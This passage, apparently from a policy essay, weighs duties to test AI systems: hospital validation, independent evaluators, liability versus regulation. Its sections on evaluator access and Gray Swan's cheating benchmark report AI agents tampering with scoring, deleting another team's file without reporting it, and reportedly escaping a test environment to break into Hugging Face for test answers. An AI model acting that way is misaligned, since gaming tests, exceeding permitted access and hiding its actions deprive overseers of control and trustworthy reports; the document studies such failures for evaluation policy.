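Bank guidance also defines model risk by its adverse financial consequences. A lender has its own money at stake when a credit model fails, and a hospital or a police force may not have the same reason to test. The banks' example shows that a buyer can validate a closed model, but not that buyers will do it when other people bear the harm.

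### Before the contract is signed

Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, adapt the testing of imaging equipment to AI tools. Their programme begins before purchase, when the clinic asks the vendor for test procedures, expected performance levels, a description of the patients in the development data, and a reference dataset with tolerance limits. If the installed tool fails the agreed criteria, the clinic may reject it.

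A buyer that starts this early can ask for a clause that allows tests and gives it access to stored predictions, or it can buy something else. This answers one of the better objections to a deployer's duty, which is that nobody can owe a test they are unable to perform. A licence might forbid the buyer to run its own tests, or the vendor might withhold the outputs that a test requires, but a buyer that accepts such terms could usually have avoided them. A small clinic has little bargaining power alone, so it may need to negotiate together with other buyers.

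An audit at Stanford's hospital showed why auditors need access to a model's past scores. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) describes the audit, which covered two models that predict which patients may die within a year, so that doctors can ask them about their wishes for care. One came from Epic, a supplier of health record software, and the other was Stanford's own. Epic's model produced new scores daily, but the auditors could not retrieve past scores and had to rely on a single download for each department. For cancer inpatients, the Epic scores were therefore two to nine months older than the doctors' judgments they were compared with, while Stanford's own scores were current. The age of the Epic scores made the comparison unfair to Epic's model.

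### Testing on past cases

Mahmood and colleagues have the clinic run the tool on two sets of cases after installation. The clinic uses the vendor's reference set to check whether the tool works as the vendor intended, and its own set to check whether that is good enough for its patients.

The size of the local set depends on how common the condition is. Lu and colleagues wanted to know whether the models predicted the right number of cases overall, so they looked at the ratio of observed to expected cases. They wanted a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.74 to 1.34 around a perfect ratio of 1. If a share p of the patients are cases, the usual approximation for the number of patients is

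n ≈ (1 − p) / (p × s²),

where s is the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio, here about 0.151. This gives 176 patients if 20 percent are cases, 66 if 40 percent are, and only 19 if 70 percent are.

These numbers are manageable, but they apply only to the patients as a whole. Suppose a minority makes up 5 percent of patients and has the same 20 percent share of cases. A random sample would need about 3,520 patients to include 176 from that group. A clinic can reduce the work by deliberately selecting more patients from small groups, and Mahmood and colleagues ask for enough cases from each. Lu and colleagues recommend checking combinations such as ethnicity and sex, although they warn that the ethnicity in a health record often differs from the patient's own description.

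The clinic also needs correct answers to compare with the model's predictions. Waiting to see which patients died would have delayed Stanford's audit by a year or more, so the auditors asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one or two years. In earlier studies, answers to this question identified between 12 and 93 percent of the patients who died, depending on the study. The audit therefore measured how well the models agreed with doctors, which is useful but doesn't show whether the models were correct.

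### Choosing the threshold

A risk score has no effect until somebody decides which scores trigger an alert. Epic supplies two preset thresholds, 0.15 and 0.45. Stanford tested 0.15 in primary care, where patients are less ill, and 0.45 on its wards.

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a patient is as bad as k unnecessary alerts, staff should get an alert whenever the risk exceeds 1/(1 + k). A threshold of 0.15 makes sense if a miss is about 5.7 times as bad as an unnecessary alert, and 0.45 if it is about 1.2 times as bad. A developer can't set k for everyone, because an unnecessary alert does more harm on an understaffed ward. *Accelerating health system innovation* reports that teams at Duke University's health innovation institute measure, among other things, alerts per shift and the cost of each false alarm and each miss.

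The formula also depends on the scores being accurate for local patients. If patients at one hospital die at twice the predicted rate, a score of 0.15 there means a real risk of 30 percent. Patients whose real risk is between 15 and 30 percent will not trigger an alert, although the hospital meant them to.

### The silent trial

Past records may be cleaner than the data a model receives in daily use. A silent trial therefore runs the model on new patients in real time, with its predictions hidden from clinicians. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using silent trials to check, among other things, whether the necessary data arrive, how long the model takes to produce a prediction, and how often it is run on patients it was not built for.

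*The silent trial* describes a silent trial of a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random affected infant above a random unaffected one, fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The team traced the failure to changes in the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format, and a corrected model did well again. A hospital using a closed commercial model could have found the failure the same way, but it would have needed the vendor to fix the model.

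A silent trial is worthwhile for a hospital that wants to use a model only on its own patients. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* argues that such a hospital can rely on local data followed by a silent phase, and that testing across many institutions matters mainly for models that will be used elsewhere. However, a silent trial cannot show how clinicians will react to the predictions, because they don't see them.

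### When to stop, and what to watch

The clinic should decide in advance which results would make it stop using the tool, since it will be tempted to make excuses for a tool it has already paid for. *CPQR technical quality control guidelines for CyberKnife® Technology*, which covers a robotic radiotherapy machine, sets two limits for the daily check of beam output, a tolerance of 2 percent and an action level of 3 percent. The clinic could likewise investigate an AI tool when its test results cross a first limit and suspend it when they cross a second.

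The hospital could not copy the numbers, though. Suppose a tool is right in 90 percent of cases and the hospital checks 100 cases a month. Chance alone will push the measured accuracy below 88 percent in about one month in five. The hospital has to check more cases or accept wider limits, and with wider limits it will take longer to notice a real decline.

Mahmood and colleagues want high-risk tools retested every year, and any tool considered for retesting after a change in software, equipment or patients. Keeping the original test set and collecting a new one helps to explain a drop in score. If the score on the old cases falls after a software update, the update is probably the cause. If the score is low only on the new cases, the patients or the equipment have probably changed. Medical practice can change too, and a tool that outlines organs according to last year's guidelines may be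 out of date even though it works as before.

### Small deployers and repeated work

Stanford's audit took 115 person-hours over eight to ten months, at a university hospital with its own data scientists. Many clinics have nobody who could do this work. Mercolli and colleagues nevertheless insist that clinics should keep the expertise in-house. Applied strictly, this would limit machine learning to large hospitals. The bank guidance is more practical, since it lets outside parties validate a model as long as the bank oversees their work. Under that approach, the deployer has to make sure that a competent test takes place but does not have to perform it.

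Shared services make on-site testing easier. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* describes three from the American College of Radiology: AI-LAB, where hospitals can evaluate models on their own data; Assess-AI, which monitors tools in use; and ARCH-AI, a quality assurance framework for departments that use AI. Vendors can also supply software that tracks a tool's performance, but the physicists' rule of independently verifying a vendor's tests should apply to that software too.

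Sharing also reduces duplicated effort. If a thousand hospitals each spent 115 hours on the same model, they would spend 115,000 hours in total, much of it working out the same method and writing the same code, which they need to do only once. But no shared service can decide how many false alarms a particular ward can tolerate, or find out whether its doctors still check the output.

Small hospitals should not be excused altogether, even though the bank guidance largely excuses small banks. *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* warns that a model trained mainly at academic medical centres may do poorly at community hospitals, which see different patients and prepare tissue samples differently. The developer's results may therefore be least likely to hold at the hospitals least able to test the model.

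## The case for testing by independent outsiders, required by the state

A developer wants to sell its model, and a hospital that has bought one wants to have spent its money well. Both gain from a good test result, and both usually decide which tests to run and what to publish. Some people conclude that outsiders must be able to produce or check the results, so that nobody has to take either organisation's word for them. Outsiders need access to do that, and companies can refuse it, so on this view the state has to require companies to grant it.

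An interested tester can mislead people without lying. Suppose a translator handles dialects so badly that it would pass only one reasonable dialect test in five. If an outsider picks a single test in advance, the translator has a 20 percent chance of passing. If the developer tries ten such tests and publishes the best result, and the tests are independent, its chance of having a pass to show is

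1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

The developer would be publishing a true result from which buyers could learn almost nothing. It could avoid this by announcing its tests beforehand and publishing every score, but an outsider would still have to check that it had done both.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) give similar reasons in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested. They find that the AI industry has no settled norms about what to disclose, and they list testing before release among the areas where information is lacking. Their motto is "trust but verify", and they argue that consumer products and energy show the benefits of using an industry's expertise while verifying its safety claims independently. But they recommend no particular law, so their report supports outside checks more than it supports making them compulsory. It also mainly covers the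 most capable general-purpose models.

The argument for requiring outside testing by law draws more on a 2022 paper on outside oversight by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), Raji's team showed that credible oversight depends on access to models, legal protection for auditors and institutional legitimacy, and that some evaluators have far more of these than others. A state can grant all three, none of which an outsider can obtain alone. Raji also helped to write the California report, so the report and the 2022 paper are not entirely independent endorsements.

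Some companies have recently given outside evaluators access without a law requiring it. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, and METR will publish its risk assessments. But a company that grants access voluntarily chooses who gets it and can withdraw it. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. A supplier of essay-marking software gets far less public attention, so it has little reason to offer access at all.

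### Degrees of independence

An in-house team usually has the most access to the system, but its employer decides what the public learns. A company that contracts an outside evaluator chooses the evaluator, often pays it, and negotiates what it may examine. An independent evaluator chooses what to test and publishes its findings without asking permission.

Few evaluators are fully independent as Adan and colleagues define independence. Evaluators must be able to choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and money. They must also be able to run the tests, repeat them and continue testing over time. Masakhane, an African research community, designed its own benchmark, Uhura, but used free credits from OpenAI to help test commercial models, including OpenAI's own. Adan and colleagues rate its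 independence as partial. Researchers in this position may avoid awkward findings to keep their access, even if nobody censors them.

More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signatories want these evaluators to keep full editorial control and to receive pay that does not depend on what they find. They also want the companies not to own or govern the evaluators, or do other significant business with them. Anthropic uses Accenture, a large consultancy, as an evaluator. Whether Accenture meets these conditions depends on what other business it does with Anthropic.

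### What each kind of access reveals

In 2017 anyone could type the Arabic greeting into a translator and see that the result was wrong, but nobody outside Facebook could find out why. Different kinds of access answer different questions:

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What it might find |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send inputs and read outputs | A translator fails on a colloquial greeting |
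| The model's internals | Examine the calculations behind an answer and use them to search for failures | A skin-lesion model relies on surgical ink |
| Documents, staff and internal systems | Read test records, inspect training data and question employees | The developer ran ten tests and published one |

Adan and colleagues cite earlier work that found queries alone insufficient for many rigorous audits. Under AEF-1, the standard they use, auditors should have at least open-ended queries and ideally access to the internals, along with enough time and computing power. The robustness tests that Tan and colleagues recommend, however, need only queries.

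The demand for deeper access comes mostly from people worried about the most capable models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an incident from July 2026 in support. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research points out that testing the finished model would have been too late, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo has an interest in the matter because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about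 timing still holds.

For ordinary systems, the useful documents are more routine, such as the past risk scores that Stanford's auditors could not get for Epic's model. A law could require suppliers to hand over such records without requiring them to host auditors in their offices.

Deeper access can also make an evaluator less independent. An embedded evaluator relies on the company for access every day, whereas someone with a public account sees little but has no obligations to the company. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* therefore proposes fixed terms under which embedded evaluators would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and have a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns.

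### Protecting evaluators and reporting flaws

Companies may cut off people's access or threaten them with legal action even if they only send queries. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish those who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Researchers proposed one for AI evaluators in 2024, and Bommasani and colleagues also favour safe harbours. A company's own promise covers only its own products, and the company may be able to withdraw it, so a statute would protect evaluators better. Neither kind of safe harbour gives evaluators more access, so a protected researcher may still see only a model's outputs.

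Evaluators also need somewhere to send what they find. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports, which matters to anyone who fears losing an account. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Many of the researchers the team spoke to did not know about existing channels, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Recipients do not share reports by default, so someone who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to report it to each company.

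The 2017 greeting was a flaw of this kind, since both Facebook's and Google's translators got it wrong. FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, would have let one person notify both companies. Users first say what sort of problem they have found, then see only the relevant questions, and can send a single standard report to several developers and databases. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The system makes flaws easier to report, but it can't force developers to fix them.

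### An assurance framework and its first trials

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) want outsiders to examine how an organisation builds a system as well as how the system performs. They call this assurance, a term from accounting. The assessor first works out who is responsible for what, then interviews everyone from executives to the people the system affects. The questions cover every stage from the original idea to monitoring. The assessor also collects data, code and documentation, and rates each part of the work as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. The ratings lead to one of four overall grades, one of which means that the assessor did not get enough access to judge.

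The researchers tried the method on two systems. At a large private firm, they interviewed four employees about an abandoned tool for tagging business documents. At a public agency, they interviewed seven people about a tool, still in testing, for allocating housing assistance.

The interviews revealed problems that no accuracy score would show. The firm had started the tagging tool because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. One of its designers said the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that tool, and some knowledge was lost when people left. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend starting assurance early, while someone still remembers why the team made its choices.

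The trials are weak evidence that the method finds robustness failures. The researchers collected no data, performance figures or documentation from either system, so they tested only the interview part of the method. They also define a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which could include a colleague from another department.

Six practitioners with experience in assurance, auditing or governance also commented on the framework. Most thought it sound, but one could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to it, arguing that internal teams know the business and the system better than outsiders do. Kim and colleagues concede that companies currently lack incentives to take part. If so, outside assurance of ordinary systems will stay rare unless somebody requires it.

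### Gray Swan's test of cheating

Gray Swan, a startup that sells AI security services, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, on 1 December 2026. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, including one that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. That benchmark shows what outsiders can measure and publish, although cheating is a different failure from misreading a dialect.

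*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan tests each model in 25 scenarios set in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

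A model's score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over the scenarios:

r = (1/25) Σₛ (runs with cheating in scenario s / all runs in scenario s)

Across 20 models, scores ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 percent, and Grok 4.7 scored 50.9 percent, according to InternetUA. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0 percent, so a buyer could not have predicted a model's score from its developer's name alone.

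Small differences between models mean little, because a model that cheated only once, in one of five runs of a single scenario, would score 0.8 percent. GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1 percent is therefore hardly distinguishable from GPT-6.2 Astra's result, but the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too large to be due to chance in a few runs.

A low score also applies only to the tasks in the test. The British government's AI Security Institute checked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models tested, including leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, took forbidden shortcuts. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that an automated monitor reviewed each run for actions that broke the rules or exceeded the permitted scope. Because the monitor may miss some cases, the institute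 treats its figures as lower bounds.

Gray Swan is independent of the developers in that it writes the tests and publishes the results itself. But it has a commercial reason to want customers to worry about unsafe AI, and it would have a reason to go easy on any developer that was also a client. It keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, so the public can't check whether the scenarios are fair, although a second evaluator could inspect them in confidence.

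The tracker also slightly weakens the case for requiring such tests by law. Outsiders can already test a publicly sold model, provided the company doesn't cut off their access. A legal requirement would add more where outsiders need internal records, or where they can't buy the system, as with a bank's credit model or software that only the police use.

### Who pays, and what a certificate means

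The AI Evaluator Forum's letter forbids pay that depends on the findings but still allows the company under test to pay the evaluator. Suppose a contract is worth $1 million a year and a harsh report makes renewal 30 percentage points less likely. The report then costs the evaluator an expected $300,000 the following year, even though the fee had no conditions attached. A regulator could remove this pressure by choosing the evaluator itself and paying it from a levy on developers. Without such a rule, a contracted evaluator is only somewhat more credible than an in-house team.

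Evaluators may also gain from the requirement. A university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm, partly funded the assurance framework, and firms like PwC could earn a great deal if the law made companies buy assurance. This is a reason for people with no such stake to test the framework, though it doesn't make the framework wrong.

A more serious objection is that audits often change nothing. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that AI audits rarely lead to anyone being held accountable, and they worry that companies will use assurance for show. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found that almost none of the government evaluation bodies in their sample had the power to act on their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations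 "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

These are good reasons to distrust a certificate that states only that a system passed. A useful one would list the exact version tested, the kinds of variation covered, the evaluator's access and the failures found. Someone would also need the authority to delay a release or restrict a use, because without it, state-required outside tests would mostly produce paperwork.

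### Scarce evaluators and secrets

There may not be enough competent evaluators. Stanford's audit of two models took 115 person-hours. Doing 10,000 audits of that size a year would require about 720 full-time auditors, each working 1,600 hours. The skills are also hard to standardise, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence.

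The state could require outside tests only for systems that can do serious harm. Bommasani and colleagues discuss thresholds based on the computing power used to build a model or on its number of users. A threshold based only on computing power would suit hospitals badly, because it would cover a popular chatbot but exempt a small model that predicts which patients will die. Outsiders could also save time by checking a sample of the developer's tests instead of repeating them all. This would draw on the developer's knowledge of the system and still make selective reporting riskier.

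Companies also have legitimate secrets. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. But evaluators can still see the material in confidence and publish their conclusions, so secrecy doesn't justify shutting them out. The public then has to trust the evaluator, which makes the evaluator's independence more important. Evaluators keep secrets too. Gray Swan hides its test items, and Tan and colleagues want regulators to hide theirs, so a developer may reasonably ask for a way to appeal a result it can't examine.

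### Unequal capacity between countries

Adan and colleagues studied three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. In an exercise published in February 2025, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and wrote the guide for annotators, while Kenya annotated and analysed the Kiswahili answers. By July, Kenyan researchers were designing new tasks about fraud and phishing, but the published reports still credit the lead institute with running them. National income does not fully explain this division of work, since there is no record of Canada running models in any of the tests.

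The division of work may affect the quality of the results. In the July exercise, the automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The records can't show that the division of work caused this, but Kenya had little control over the scorer, and Kiswahili speakers are most likely to notice when it makes mistakes in Kiswahili.

Adan and colleagues also examined 12 African evaluation projects and rated only two as highly independent, Sunbird AI in Uganda and SAfriSenti in South Africa. Both controlled their resources as well as the design of their tests. Control of resources is linked to independence partly by definition, as the researchers admit, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The cost of computing was not always the obstacle. One of Sunbird's studies used about 20 hours of processor time, and a Barcelona team analysed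 fetal scans from five African countries on a single consumer-grade graphics card. The African hospitals supplied the scans but did not design the evaluation or carry out the analysis.

A country with no leading AI developer has less power to demand access to models. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty such jurisdictions and found that, outside the European Union, none legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated. Such a country can still set conditions for the hospitals, banks and schools that use the models on its territory. It can also ask for more access and responsibility in joint tests. Adan and colleagues want every participant in these tests to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work.

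## The case against a general duty to test

A duty to test makes sense only if testing does enough good to be worth requiring, and sceptics doubt that it does. They argue that a passed test makes people trust a system too much, and that nobody can say what the duty requires. These two arguments, if correct, would defeat any duty to test. Their other arguments would only limit it, and concern which tests are worth running, whether the law should require them in advance, how much to ask of small firms, and which systems no test could justify.

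### Attacks that nobody carries out

Much research on worst-case robustness imagines an attacker with an odd handicap. The attacker receives a randomly chosen input x and may add a change δ to it, looking for the change that makes the model most wrong:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here y is the right answer, L measures the error, and ε limits the size of the change, usually so that people will hardly notice it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found these rules in more than fifty papers on defending models. They then looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and found no convincing example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture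 to get past a copyright filter, because viewers will put up with it. ε is also a poor measure of what people notice, since shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible but usually counts as a large change.

Security practice seemed to support this. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argued that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. (A gradient shows which small changes to an input would increase the model's error fastest.) In their 2023 slides on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues report searching a public database of AI incidents and finding none caused by adversarial examples. They also examined phishing pages that had left a security company's detector uncertain, of which there were about 9,000 in July 2022 alone. The vast majority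 were unlike anything in the training data, and some of the others used tricks that had been known for decades. But a database of reported incidents leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and Apruzzese and colleagues conclude in the slides that they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

The complaint is still current. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats it for software that detects network intrusions, since outsiders normally can't query such a system or see its gradients. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) surveys attacks on AI systems that search the web and write up what they find. It reports that 55.9 percent of the studies used simulated or offline material and only 32.4 percent used the real web.

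Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, work out when it pays to harden a model against attack. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a share p of its inputs are attacks, and every attack on it succeeds. A hardened model has the lower accuracy A − z, but keeps that accuracy under attack. If all errors cost the same, and training costs nothing extra, hardening pays only when

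z < A × p.

With 95 percent accuracy and attacks making up 1 percent of inputs, hardening the model is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by at most 0.95 percentage points, assuming a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error. If an attack does ten times as much harm, the limit rises to about 8.7 points.

Raff and colleagues advise most companies not to harden their models, but they make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models many others build on. Antivirus makers are also exposed, because anyone can buy a copy of the product and take it apart. Raff and colleagues see little danger to hospitals at present, because an attacker with enough access to alter a scan could more easily alter the patient's record.

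These objections don't count against testing for ordinary variation. Testing a model is different from hardening it, and Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of predictions whether or not anyone expects an attack. The phishing pages that confused the detector were an example of distribution shift. Gilmer and colleagues also wanted more work on naturally occurring changes, such as an object that moves in the background of a picture. Their criticism does show that a developer should test for typos, snow and dialects before spending its testing budget on invisible noise.

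### Tests that reassure too much

A passed test can do harm if it makes people less careful. Suppose a diagnostic model is wrong in 5 percent of cases and doctors catch 80 percent of its errors, so 1 percent of patients get a wrong diagnosis. The developer then tests the model, repairs some faults and reduces its error rate to 4 percent. If doctors trust the model more because of the test and now catch only half of its errors, 2 percent of patients get a wrong diagnosis, twice as many as before the model was improved.

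Those numbers are invented, but robustness tests have misled people in practice. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later researchers found weaker than first reported. The original testers had often failed to find the most damaging changes. Some reported that a model held up better against an attacker who knew everything about it than against one who knew less. That result should have made them suspicious, because the better-informed attacker can always copy the other. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) cites another example. Researchers often test image models on artificial distortions, but one study found that these models still fail when the lighting or pose changes in real photographs.

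Even a mathematical proof of robustness can reassure people too much. Researchers call a model certifiably robust on an input if they can prove that no change to the input below a set size will alter the model's answer. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues that certification is far from ready for widespread use in securing AI. A buyer might assume that such a certificate covers every change too small to see, but it could easily exclude shifting an image by one pixel.

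Developers can also tune a system to the test. Gilmer and colleagues mention Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Even if the tests are hidden, as Tan and colleagues want, a developer may learn roughly what they contain after failing them a few times.

The best reply is that people also trust untested systems too much, and a test can give them reason to trust a system less. Raji and colleagues describe how Amazon marketed its face recognition service to police with a confidence threshold of 80 or 85 percent. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, ran the service at its default setting, and it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon responded that police should use a threshold of 95 or 99 percent.

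To defeat the duty, a sceptic would have to show that testing usually does more harm by creating false confidence than good by prompting repairs and warnings. The 18 defences show only that researchers often tested badly. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warns that some failures may appear only in realistic use. Both are good reasons to be modest about test results. A developer can report that a model passed a particular dialect test without calling the model safe.

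### What the duty would require

A general duty to "test for robustness" does not specify which changes to test or how much loss of accuracy is acceptable. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) says there is no consensus on the standard for AI developers or on who should set it. Raji and colleagues report a deeper problem, raised by the legal scholar Bryan Choi, that no amount of testing can prove complex software free of bugs, so a court has no obvious point at which to decide that a developer has done enough.

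Raji and colleagues reply that many failures are far from that point. In 2015 the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sent someone else to take their English exam in Britain. ETS classified 58 percent of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39 percent as questionable. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, lacked the expertise to check these results but began cancelling visas. Experts later put the error rate at 1 to 30 percent. If those rates apply to the tests marked invalid, ETS wrongly invalidated between about 340 and 10,200 of them. People who disagree about the right value of ε can still agree that somebody should have checked the software before the Home Office cancelled any visas.

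The lack of agreed methods is therefore a good argument against a statute that fixes tests and pass marks for every kind of system, but a poor one against having any duty at all. A law could instead require developers to choose suitable tests, give their reasons and publish the results. But AI Frontiers warns that too much emphasis on procedure leads to "accountability theatre", or paperwork that makes nothing safer. As with outside audits, someone needs the power to act on the results. Agreed practice can also develop without a statute. According to Raji and colleagues, aviation companies worked out many of their engineering standards among themselves, without active government intervention.

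### Paying for harm instead

The state could also leave developers to decide how much to test and make them pay for the harm their systems cause. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) models this choice using the amount spent on care, x, the probability of an accident, p(x), and the harm it would do, h. Society is best off when the total x + p(x)h is as small as possible. Under strict liability, injurers pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. The developer therefore bears the whole total and has an incentive to choose the x that minimizes it, even if no regulator knows what that is.

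Suppose a failure would do $10 million of harm, and testing reduces its probability as follows:

| Spent on testing | Chance of failure | Developer's expected cost if it always pays | Developer's expected cost if it pays one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| $200,000 | 4% | $600,000 | $240,000 |
| $500,000 | 2% | $700,000 | $520,000 |

A developer that always pays for the harm it causes will spend $200,000 on testing, which is also the best amount for society. A regulator that mistakenly required $500,000 of testing would waste money. But if victims succeed in only one case in ten, the developer does best by not testing at all. So does a firm with only $1 million, because it can't pay the other $9 million in damages.

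In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) gives four factors for choosing between liability and rules set in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. These factors can be applied to software that marks students' essays.

The developer usually knows more than an education ministry about how the software works, which favours liability. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, adds that lawsuits reveal information about new technologies that regulators lack, and give companies a reason to keep testing after release. However, a developer that has never tested its software on dialect spelling may know no more than the ministry about how the software handles it. Liability gives the developer a reason to find out only if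 it expects to pay damages.

Whether a company could pay damages depends on its size and on the harm. A large company can compensate some students for lost university places, but a startup might not be able to, and a startup whose medical software injured thousands of patients almost certainly couldn't. Insurance helps if insurers can see how careful a company is and charge accordingly. Test results are one of the few things an insurer could look at, so liability might lead companies to test even without a law requiring it.

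The strongest argument against relying on liability here is that companies may escape being sued. A student who loses marks for dialect spelling sees a low mark but does not know the reason for it. Shavell thinks liability works well where victims naturally see how the harm came about, and that regulation may do better where the state has to make an effort to find out. Courts could raise damages to make up for the cases that never reach them. If one victim in ten succeeds, tenfold damages restore the incentive, but only for companies that can pay them.

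Administrative costs favor liability in some cases and testing rules in others. A testing rule adds costs for every product, while liability costs little until someone is harmed, so liability is attractive for very unlikely accidents, as the National Academies' *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* points out. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the parties' own time cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. No student will sue over a lost mark that is worth less than the cost of suing, even if a very cheap test would have prevented the loss.

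For essay-marking software, then, liability alone looks weak. In the 1983 working paper of the same title, Shavell concluded that liability should mainly control ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little and injurers sometimes escape paying. Sharkey recommends the same combination for AI, as is used for medicines.

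Sceptics who prefer liability also cannot easily object that nobody knows how much testing is enough, because under a negligence rule a court has to decide that. AI Frontiers doubts that judges have the expertise. Strict liability avoids the question, but it makes careful developers pay for harm as well as careless ones. Liability is a way of getting developers to take care, so it may replace a statute about testing, but it does not remove the moral reason to test.

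### The burden on small firms

Some of the cost of testing is the same however many customers a company has. A $200,000 testing programme adds $2 per customer for a company with 100,000 customers and $200 for one with 1,000. Legal work also costs small companies more per customer. According to AI Frontiers, American lawmakers were considering more than 1,000 AI-related bills in mid-2025, most of them in the states. Large AI companies have teams to deal with such rules, while small ones may struggle even to keep track of them.

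Liability doesn't remove this problem. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that innovation often depends on protection from lawsuits, and gives Covid vaccines and rocket launches as examples. The essay proposes a compromise in which companies or a standards body agree on best practices, and any company that follows them is largely safe from claims. A startup with a better idea could ignore the practices and rely on insurance. This would burden newcomers less than a compulsory test, but protection from lawsuits won't attract a company with too little money to be worth suing.

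A misdiagnosis by a small company's software also harms the patient as much as one by a large company's. Small firms have a good claim to simple rules, shared tools and lighter duties for low-risk products, but not to an exemption for dangerous ones. Many useful tests are cheap, such as the typo and paraphrase tests that Romanou and colleagues ran in minutes. Some small firms might gain from publishing their test results, since a hospital otherwise has little reason to choose an unknown supplier over a famous one.

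### Systems that no test can justify

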